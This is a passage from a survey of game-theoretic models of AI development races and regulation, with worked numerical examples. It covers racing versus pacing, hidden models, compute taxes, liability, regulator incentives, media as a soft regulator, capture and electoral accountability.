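Suppose time is measured in years, *g* is 0.5, α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and *r* is 0.15. A year of full-speed work then raises a firm's own profits by 22 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Suppose also that both firms start at the safety threshold and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it.

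If both firms race forever, their profits grow at the rate α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster shrink the value of future profits at the rate *r* + λ. Racing is then worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

years of current profit. If both instead keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger, and pacing is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

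λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With these numbers, the critical hazard is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or about a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. At that hazard, both paths are worth ten years of profit. Racing is worth 7.7 years of profit if the hazard is 0.08 and 12.5 years if it is 0.03.

### Racing, pacing and the range where both are stable

The firms may not follow the path they would both prefer. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm races to catch up if it is behind. If it is ahead, it may race to some distance above the threshold, but then it pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up. Pacing firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along with it.

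| Hazard | With the numbers above | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.10 | Pacing |

There are two cutoffs because a firm loses less profit growth when its rival slows down too than when it slows down alone. A firm that drops from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its profits. If its rival also slows down, the firm gets back (1 − *g*)β, because the rival takes its customers less quickly. If the rival keeps racing, the danger has to outweigh the full (1 − *g*)α.

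A firm that slows down on its own reduces the danger only if it is ahead, because a leader can wait at the threshold until its rival arrives. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 (per unit of its initial profit rate) by waiting and then racing, but 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races at once. A firm level with a rival that is certain to race can't reduce the danger at all, which is the cancellation that Tan found. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a policy of racing in every situation therefore can't hold, because a leader would abandon it.

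The hazard may also rise as firms move further beyond the threshold. The cutoffs then apply to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing, the effective hazard in this example is 0.064, so both strategies are equilibria.

A grim trigger does not lower the first cutoff. Up to the second cutoff, permanent pacing is possible only if both firms prefer it to permanent racing. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and the paper notes that firms would pace at lower hazards if they also cared about harm to society.

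Restraint also becomes harder if it starts late. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that stop still bear the risk until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms would rather wait than race only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, racing is worth more to both, even though they would have preferred pacing from the start.

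### Hidden models

Developers often have models that outsiders have not seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. Rivals can't see a model, and it creates no profit or risk, until it is deployed. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

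In the example with a hazard of 0.08, secret racing is worth 12.5 − 4.8 × exp(−0.08*L*) years of profit, compared with 10 for pacing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is at most 8.2 years. With a hazard of 0.06, the limit is 2.1 years, and at 0.05 it is zero. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium with any lag, but so is racing. Disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Equilibrium here means only that neither firm would depart from its plan at the outset.

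A government could shorten the lag by requiring disclosure, or by placing evaluators inside companies. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, which tests AI models, as an example of such an evaluator. But they assume that a hidden model is harmless until its release. If a company could lose control of a model during internal use, a long lag would hide that danger as well as the company's lead.

Better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from developing new systems and disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a fixed point. Either firm can end the race there by stopping first, because the hazard is high enough that the other would rather stop too than continue alone.

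If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop only after confirming that the other has. With slow enough monitoring, both may race until disaster strikes. Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while at intermediate levels of trust both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. A small improvement in transparency can then make matters worse, because a firm that can detect a stop sooner loses less by waiting for the other to stop, which undermines a plan to stop together. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive, because the rival will quickly see it and follow.

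### Which policies move the cutoffs

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not model a government, but its formulas can show what several policies would do. These figures use the earlier example with a constant hazard.

| Policy | Lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium | Highest hazard at which racing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster safety research (*g* = 0.8) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
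| A flat 50 per cent tax on profits | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A progressive tax that halves α and β | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| A 2 per cent annual chance that the state closes both firms while either is above the threshold | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A flat tax doesn't change a firm's choice between racing and pacing because it takes the same share of profits from both. A progressive tax discourages racing because it takes a larger share of the extra profit from getting ahead. The threat of closure adds directly to the hazard because, to a firm, it is another way of losing all its future profits. A penalty that fell only on the firm above the threshold would have a stronger effect, since a firm could then avoid it by slowing down alone.

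Faster safety research has the largest effect in the table, but this depends on how the hazard varies with distance. If it starts at zero and rises, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms, because the firms then move into danger only slowly. The model also assumes that *g* is the same whatever the firms do. If researchers need frontier systems to make progress on safety, as supporters of racing argue, pacing would slow safety research too.

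Patience makes pacing more likely when danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. The paper assumes that the discount rate doesn't depend on the danger. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that higher existential risk makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it. If firms react the same way, a rising hazard would push them towards restraint less than the formulas imply.

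### How many firms, and how well funded

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of developers affects when AGI arrives and how risky it is. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

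They also find a critical market size, a number of firms below which achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms and above which the expected value is negative. Firms race even when it is negative because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size and more dangerous if it is above.

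A smaller model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of *n* firms puts a share *y* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. It reaches AGI at an annual rate of its resources times *y*, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability *y*. Success gives the winner 1 and the others 0, a disaster costs every firm 1, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If ρ is the discount rate divided by one firm's resources, the equilibrium share solves

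(3*n* − 1)*y*² + (4ρ − *n* + 1)*y* − ρ = 0.

| Firms | Risk of disaster, resources of 0.1 each | Risk of disaster, resources of 1 each | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | Positive |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | Positive |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | Zero |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | Negative |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | Negative |

The critical number of firms here is three. With fewer, each firm wants AGI to arrive soon, which gives it a reason to spend on speed besides beating its rivals. If resources are ample, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so each firm can put a larger share of its resources into safety. With more than three firms, each would prefer AGI to arrive later, so it holds back its spending on speed. Ample resources weaken that restraint, because one firm's caution no longer delays AGI by much.

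The small model also shows why firms race for a prize with a negative expected value. With five firms and resources of 1 each, every firm's expected payoff is −0.13. A firm that stopped spending on speed while the others carried on would get −0.26.

### Four ways to intervene

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues discuss four policies that can improve welfare in some environments, and the small model shows which conditions each policy depends on.

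The first is consolidation. With total resources fixed at 1, the risk of disaster is 29 per cent with ten firms, 22 per cent with two and 14 per cent with one. But rivals abroad complicate the case for mergers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western projects, but finds its effect on the race with China unclear, because the United States might speed up or slow down and China might speed up too. It also raises the possibility that separate projects might compete to be safer, which a merger would prevent.

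*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is less favourable to consolidation. If a firm's rival stands still, the firm keeps the full growth rate α from racing and gains nothing from the rival's restraint. It therefore paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, or 0.10 in the example, while two competing firms can pace once the hazard reaches 0.05. The models' results differ because firms race for different reasons in each. Removing rivals makes a race for a single prize less urgent, but it does not reduce the profits a firm earns from its own progress.

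Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, can raise or lower the risk that AGI ends in disaster, depending on the number of firms. With two firms in the small model, cutting each firm's resources from 1 to 0.1 raises that risk from 21 to 24 per cent and delays the expected arrival of AGI from 2.3 years to 21. The small model does not account for anything society might learn in the extra years. If independent safety research made AGI even moderately safer over two decades, the cap would reduce the risk overall. With more than three firms, a cap both delays AGI and lowers the risk.

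Commitment devices work because firms respond to each other's caution. Suppose two firms have resources of 1 each and would normally put 21 per cent into speed. If one can bind itself to 17 per cent, the other's best response is to drop to 20 per cent. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.146 to 0.152 and the second's from 0.146 to 0.194. The firm that did not commit gains much more, so each would prefer the other to go first. If a government binds both at once, neither has to go first. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

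The last policy is a cautious public project. According to the Harris School, the model suggests that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the small model, whether the firms become more careful depends on who benefits if the public project wins. Suppose the government adds a third developer that has resources of 1 and spends only 10 per cent of them on speed. If its success leaves the two private firms with nothing, each raises its spending on speed from 21 to 23 per cent. The overall risk still falls from 21 to 20 per cent, because the public project sometimes wins. If the private firms share the prize when it succeeds, they cut their spending on speed to 20 per cent, and the risk falls to 18 per cent. A public project would therefore reduce risk more if it licensed its technology to the firms it had beaten.

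### The price of computing power

A government can also influence developers through the price of what they buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety level *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance.

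Performance rises with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power *b*. Safety rises with the computing power spent on safety, raised to the power *a*, but falls with performance raised to the power θ. (The original uses β and α for *b* and *a*.) If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *k*, its safety level changes by a factor of

*k*^(*a* − θ*b*).

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and a developer with an *s* of 9 buys four times as much of each input. If θ is 2, its safety level halves to 4.5, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90 to 82 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93 per cent. When developers are identical, higher prices for computing power increase safety if and only if θ is greater than *a*/*b*, meaning that greater capability reduces safety by more than the extra safety spending raises it. If θ is below that ratio, a tax on computing power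 makes AI more dangerous.

This reason for doubting resource limits differs from the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where the effect of limits depends on the number of firms. Here it depends on how safety scales with spending, and a regulator would need to know both. Jensen and colleagues point to an experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but this is weak evidence about θ for systems far more capable than those of 2022.

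Subsidies for a single developer are even harder to judge. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can put its spare computing power into safety. But when θ is not too low, a small subsidy reduces safety. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize does not depend on how capable the winning system is. A developer that valued capability for its own sake would not put all its spare computing power into safety.

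Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk either. If one developer thinks safety is difficult and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to the first, provided only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views are closer, it can be safer to subsidise the less careful one. The same is often true if the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, because the more fearful one will not cut many corners even without a subsidy.

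To reach these results, Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of assumptions and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. The claims describe the model reliably over the range they tested, but because they were not proved, there could be exceptions outside it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is another way to change a developer's payoffs. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between deploying a possibly unsafe system now and testing it for one more period. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

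With a single firm, private and public interests match when the share of the harm that the firm pays for equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus consumers' gains. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should be liable for a quarter of the harm, or 100 if it could cause 400. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back systems that were worth releasing.

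Competition causes two further problems that liability does not solve. Firms may deploy too early because they want the first-mover advantage, sometimes only because each expects the other to deploy early. When pre-release tests are unreliable, firms may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experience. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' systems are similar, because both are then more likely to be safe, in which case a firm that waits loses market share to a rival with a working product. Choi and colleagues conclude that policy should also reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity of systems, and that direct regulation may be justified where this isn't possible.

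Their model fits harms that a company can notice, stop and pay for, because they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and cause no further damage. It is of little use for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse or that bankrupts the company. A court can't collect damages from a firm that no longer exists, so liability for such an event would have to take effect beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

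### Governments as scenery

Critics of this approach argue that it treats AI companies as the players and governments as background. They say a company that won the race would still have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would require power over every government on Earth, which governments have no reason to allow. On this view, governments will decide how the race ends, so it is a mistake to model it as a contest between firms.

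The criticism is accurate about *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which doesn't include a government. It is partly accurate about the models of prices and market structure, in which a policymaker chooses a policy and the firms respond. These models can show what a policy would do if a government adopted it and kept to it, but not whether a government would do so, because the policymaker has no payoffs of its own.

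With a disaster hazard of 0.03, a 2 per cent annual chance that the government closes the firms is enough to make pacing an equilibrium. But if the firms have already crossed the threshold and a foreign rival is close behind, a government that fears losing its lead may prefer to leave them open. If the firms foresee this, the threat of closure adds nothing to the hazard and they race.

Adding the government as a player would therefore change the result, toward either more restraint or less. A government that suffers losses the firms ignore, such as deaths, has more reason than they do to want restraint. A government in a race with another state may push its firms to go faster. Combining the two kinds of model would require a game in which states choose policies for firms that compete across borders, and none of the models above does this.

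### Protecting incumbents

Other critics worry that governments will intervene too readily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among those who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The policies in these models give them some grounds for concern. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which an established company would also want if it cared only about its profits. In the small model, where each firm has resources of 1, a firm's expected payoff is −0.13 with five firms and 0.15 with two. A company's lobbying for fewer rivals therefore does not show whether it wants safety, profit or both.

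The models leave out most of the harm a government could do by mistakenly limiting the number of firms. Firms in the small model compete only for a prize, so consumers lose nothing when there are fewer firms. In reality, customers would pay higher prices, and a protected company might become careless about safety. Established firms might also influence the regulator meant to restrain them.

Knowing where the danger comes from helps distinguish useful rules from protectionist ones. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk depends only on the most capable system, and a newcomer below the safety threshold endangers nobody. Restricting such newcomers would protect incumbents without directly reducing the hazard, while limits on the frontier would restrict the incumbents themselves. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, every developer adds its own risk of disaster, so there can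 be a safety reason to keep newcomers out. The case for licensing small developers therefore depends on whether their systems are dangerous in themselves.

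## Theory: regulators, voters, users and the press

The models in the previous section gave policymakers no payoffs and left out the public. In other models, regulators choose whether to do their job, and users choose whether to adopt what developers sell. Most of these models use evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour. Its players copy more successful players of their own kind rather than working out each other's best moves, so strategies with higher payoffs spread.

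### How a strategy spreads

Suppose a share *y* of developers build safe systems and the rest build unsafe ones. The replicator equation gives the speed at which that share changes:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*) × (payoff from safe − payoff from unsafe).

The product *y*(1 − *y*) is largest when developers are evenly split and zero when they all do the same thing, because then there is nobody different to copy. If *y* is 0.5 and the payoff from safe development is 0.4 higher, the speed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. After a tenth of a unit of time, the share of safe developers rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Payoffs depend on what everyone else is doing, so they then change, and the modeller repeats the calculation.

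Any state that the process returns to after a small disturbance is also a Nash equilibrium. The method's main advantage is that it shows which equilibrium a population will reach from a given starting point, though not how long that takes, because its unit of time has no fixed length in months or years.

### Regulators who would rather not regulate

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three populations: users, developers and regulators. In each encounter, a user adopts or declines a system, a developer makes it safe or unsafe, and a regulator enforces the rules or saves the expense. In their numerical examples, adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user, and each adoption brings 4 to the developer and 4 in funding to the regulator. Safety costs the developer 0.5, enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an offender costs the regulator another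 0.5 and the offender 1.5. If an unsafe system costs its user 4, the payoffs when the user adopts are:

| Developer and regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe, does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe, enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe, does not enforce | −4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user declines, nobody gains anything, and a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 they spent.

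A regulator always does better by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out. Unsafe development then has a payoff of 4, compared with 3.5 for safe development, so safe development dies out too. Once fewer than half of developers build safely, users stop adopting AI, and everyone ends up with nothing. A larger fine would not help, because no regulator is left to impose it. If an unsafe system were still worth something to its user, users would keep adopting AI, but all of it would be unsafe.

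Regulators therefore need a reason to do their job. The government could reward them for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the reward is 2, or 1.5 after the cost of punishing the offender, and all users adopt. Regulators then do better by enforcing whenever more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe whenever more than a third of regulators enforce. This produces a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators then have few offenders to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return.

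As long as users keep adopting, on average over a full cycle two-thirds of developers are safe and one-third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine leaves the average share of safe developers unchanged and halves the average share of regulators who enforce, because less enforcement is enough to deter developers. Doubling the regulators' net reward raises the average share of safe developers to five-sixths. In this model, the average behavior of developers and regulators depends on the other group's incentives.

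In the second option, users can see each regulator's record and adopt only systems overseen by a regulator that enforces. A regulator that does not enforce then saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4. If all users behave this way, full enforcement, full safety and full adoption are stable together without a government reward. But if few people use AI at the start, regulators have little funding to lose, and enforcement may never begin.

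Conditional trust also fails when enforcement is too expensive. If it costs 5, a regulator does better to lose the 4 than to enforce the rules. Careful users can then be worse off than careless ones, because they turn down imperfect systems that would still have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should fund the capacity to test advanced systems and should help users tell good regulators from bad ones.

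Conditional trust works in this model only because a regulator's funding rises with adoption. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing if users stopped using AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which had language models play a version of the game, suggests that the funding could come from a tax on AI sales or from public budgets that grow with AI use. But funding that grows with sales also gives a regulator a reason to want more sales, which could make it reluctant to warn people against a product.

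The model also assumes that there are many regulators and that they copy the most successful ones. That could describe private audit firms competing for work, but it poorly describes a country's only AI agency.

Trust in this model means adopting the product. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead defines trust as checking a developer's behaviour less often, which is probably closer to how people treat a product they already use. The paper finds that easy monitoring matters because without it companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

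### The press as a soft regulator

Most users can't inspect an AI system, let alone the agency that oversees it, so they rely on what others report. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether journalism could keep developers acting safely without a government regulator. Their examples of companies responding to bad publicity include Google, which adjusted its search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza, and OpenAI, which dropped contract terms that stopped departing staff from criticising it. These problems were fairly cheap to fix, so the examples are little evidence of whether publicity could make a company give up a profitable product.

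In the model, users can adopt everything, refuse everything, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate and correctly identify a developer as safe or unsafe with probability *q*, but following them takes a fixed amount off the user's payoff. Bad media have no such deduction and are right half the time. In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.9. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product, loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, and loses 0.05 by following good media. The developer gains 0.4 from each adoption and loses 0.2 by making its product safe.

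With these numbers, reading good media is a user's best choice only when between 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, it is better to refuse everything. If more are safe, it is better to adopt everything and save the effort of reading.

A developer cares how much safety improves its coverage. A safe developer gets a good report with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*, a difference of 2*q* − 1. Safety therefore pays only if the share of users who follow good media is greater than

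cost of safety / ((2*q* − 1) × value of an adoption).

Here that is 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.4), or 62.5 per cent of users. If reporting is less than 75 per cent accurate, safe development isn't worthwhile even when everyone reads the reports. If safety cost only 0.1, accuracy of 62.5 per cent would be enough, again if everyone read them. With *q* at 0.9, the formula implies that safe development stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation broke down when the cost passed about 0.25.

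Once journalism has helped make most products safe, users stop paying for reports and adopt every product. Unsafe developers then return, and reports become worth paying for again. Readers pay for the reports, but people who never read them also get safer products.

The system can also collapse permanently, leaving no safe developers and no users. When the four user strategies start with equal shares, the system cycles if half of developers are safe at the outset but collapses if only 45 per cent are. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with a lower cost of safety, and 38.6 per cent led to collapse. That percentage depends on how fast each strategy spreads, and the equations printed in the paper slow down common strategies more than the standard replicator equation does. In simulations of small populations whose members sometimes changed strategy at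 random, cooperation recovered even when everyone started out uncooperative.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds the press to the three-party game as a self-interested player that can investigate developers or regulators. Reporting on regulators could give users the information they need for conditional trust. The model leaves out biased outlets and users who hear conflicting reports. It also counts only harm to the person using the product, so it can't show whether the press would restrain a developer whose system endangers people who don't use it.

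### When declining is expensive

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models false information produced with AI as a game between three parties. It adds two losses to the earlier model's payoffs, one for governments that fail to regulate and one for users who do without AI.

The government's loss from not regulating reverses the result that regulators never act. If the benefit of regulating plus this loss exceeds the cost of regulating, the government regulates regardless of what firms and users do. Assuming such a loss is reasonable if voters blame the government when things go wrong, but the model takes that blame as given.

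The loss users suffer by declining the system has the opposite effect. Suppose accurate information is worth 4, false information costs 4 and using the system costs 1. Users who lose nothing by declining will adopt only if more than 62.5 per cent of the information is accurate. If declining costs them 3, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. If it costs them more than 5, they adopt even when all the information is false, so firms no longer risk losing them.

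In the misinformation model by Li and colleagues, a firm produces accurate information if its market incentives (sales revenue and avoided reputational damage) and regulatory incentives (the reward for compliance and the avoided fine) add up to more than the cost of accuracy. If each set of incentives is worth 3 and accuracy costs 5, both are necessary, but if either were worth 6, it would be enough by itself. The equations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that neither regulation nor market incentives can control misinformation alone, only that this is true for some values. The model also assumes that false information earns no revenue even when users adopt it, which leaves out a main reason for producing it.

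### Regulators who move first

In the evolutionary models, all the parties adjust at the same time, but in practice a legislature usually passes a law first and companies then decide how to respond. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm (the leader) commits before its rivals (the followers). *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) proposed treating AI regulation this way, with either the regulator or the firms as leader, depending on the field and how capable the systems are.

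The followers may also move in sequence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, who builds a base system, and a specialist, who adapts it for a use such as medicine. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either or both. The general developer then raises safety from zero, and the specialist can raise it further. Each firm pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and in this example the firms split the revenue equally.

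With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, because a small further increase would then cost it exactly as much as its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5. The same reasoning, starting with the specialist and working backwards, gives the other rows:

| Rule | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
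| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second and third rows show the backfiring effect in the paper's title. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the general developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The specialist stops at the legal minimum, and the product is less safe than with no law. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both firms share the revenue and costs rise with the square of effort.

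The rule in the last row makes the product safer and both firms richer because it requires both to invest more. Laufer and colleagues suggest, as Bueno de Mesquita does, that this may explain why some firms call for regulation.

The table also suggests that each firm has a reason to lobby for regulation of the other. The general developer does best when a strict rule binds only the specialist, and the specialist does best when the rule binds only the general developer. The split of revenue could weaken this incentive, since in the full model the firms bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule.

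A weak rule can backfire only if the general developer would have invested in safety anyway. In this model it would have, because safer products earn more. If the main danger were to people who never buy the product, both firms might invest nothing in safety without a rule, and a weak rule would then have no investment to displace.

Like the policymakers in the previous section, this regulator has no payoffs, so the model does not explain why it picks one minimum over another or why it would resist a firm that wants a different one.

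### Capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this can happen without corruption, because an agency may depend on companies for information. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI.

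The classic formal theory, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), has three levels: a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes finds evidence that would cost the firm money, which it can report or hide. The firm can offer the agency favours to hide the evidence, but these have to be discreet, so they are worth much less to the agency than they cost the firm.

Suppose a report that an AI system is dangerous would cost its developer $2 billion, so the developer would give up as much as that to prevent it. If just 1 per cent of that $2 billion reaches officials through future jobs and other favours, the legislature must make honest reporting worth at least $20 million to them. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, the reward only has to cover the regulator's costs, because developers can't offer the regulator anything. When they can, the reward has to grow with the industry. The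 legislature could instead reduce how much the developer stands to lose from such a report.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what the right rules are, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. He gives no equations, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the public can exert 8 units of political pressure, while the industry starts with 1 unit and gains 50 per cent a year. The industry overtakes the public after about five years. If policymakers need six years to understand the harms, they are too late. If the industry's growth slows to 25 per cent a year, they have about nine years.

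But Callander argues that people learn most about a technology by using it, so knowledge grows with the industry too. If the harms become clear only when the industry is ten times its present size, it will already have passed 8. In that case, slowing the industry gives policymakers more years but no advantage. They have to learn more while the industry is small instead, or prevent its size from turning into political power.

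Callander proposes two ways to do the latter. Before the industry is strong, legislators could give authority to an independent agency, preferably a new one dedicated to AI. They could also keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs and the most public sympathy.

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, found that competition between firms makes it harder for a regulator to learn what those firms know about the harm an innovation might do. The second proposal, breaking up an industry, could therefore leave the regulator politically stronger but less well informed.

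Learning from use also assumes that a society can survive its mistakes. Callander's argument suits harms that build up gradually and that later rules can reduce, such as fraud or job losses. A society cannot wait to observe the harm when that harm could be an irreversible catastrophe.

### Putting voters in the model

Few models of AI policy include voters. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticize existing models for neglecting the social context of AI development, but they mainly want to add users and institutions as players. Roussel and colleagues note that their model of two states omits, among other things, the ruling party's wish to stay in power.

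*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) is an exception. In its model, two parties compete by promising to limit automation and to share out the extra income it creates. Each promises whatever will win a majority, which makes the worker in the middle of the skill range decisive. A worker who earns 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of losing the job to automation expects to lose 4, and will accept the risk only if paid more than 4.

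When automation is very productive, the winning policy is to automate as much as possible and share all the gains among workers. When it is less productive, the winning policy limits automation enough to protect skilled workers, including the median worker, whose vote decides the election. Less skilled workers still face redundancy without compensation, so the election does not necessarily protect those most at risk. The model is about jobs and does not include the risk of catastrophe or a foreign rival.

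Models of electoral accountability describe more generally when the prospect of an election makes a politician act in the public interest. Suppose an incumbent values another term at 10, and the growth and goodwill she would lose by restricting AI developers at 1. If she doesn't restrict them, voters have a 40 per cent chance of finding out, which would cut her chance of re-election by 50 percentage points. Her expected loss from inaction is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, so she imposes the restrictions.

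Now suppose an industry group promises to campaign against anyone who supports restrictions, which would cut her chance of re-election by 15 points. Restricting developers now leaves her 2.5 worse off, so she leaves them alone. The threat is enough to deter her, and the group never has to pay for the campaign. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, described a similar effect in American politics. He told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that many candidates will find it easier to say nothing when faced with groups that might spend $20 million in a single race.

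Candidates' silence also makes voters less likely to learn about the issue or to vote on it. If the chance that voters find out falls from 40 to 15 per cent, the expected loss from inaction is only 0.75, and the incumbent won't impose restrictions even if the industry makes no threat. Callander argues that politicians can ignore people whose votes don't depend on an issue, whatever those people think about it. Good reporting makes voters more likely to learn about the issue and to vote on it, so the press matters even if no user ever switches products.

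The incumbent's incentives also depend on the stage of her career. In her last term, re-election is worth nothing to her, so voters can't motivate her by threatening to vote her out. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos found in *Political accountability under moral hazard* that when voters set incentives optimally, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working and the most vulnerable to being voted out.

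Voters must also be willing to carry out their threat. By election day the decision about AI has been made, and a voter who looks only to the future may prefer to keep an incumbent who is competent in other ways. *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability* (Blumenthal and Nunnari, 2026) models voters who want competent politicians but also want to reward fair conduct and punish unfair conduct. The wish to punish gives them a reason to vote against a capable incumbent. That prospect may make her work harder, but voters may also lose a good politician.

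Rare disasters are especially hard for elections to prevent. Suppose a policy of racing raises incomes and carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe during a four-year term is 96 per cent, so voters who judge the government by results will usually reward it for racing. An election can encourage restraint only if enough voters judge the government by the risk it takes.

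### A user is not a voter

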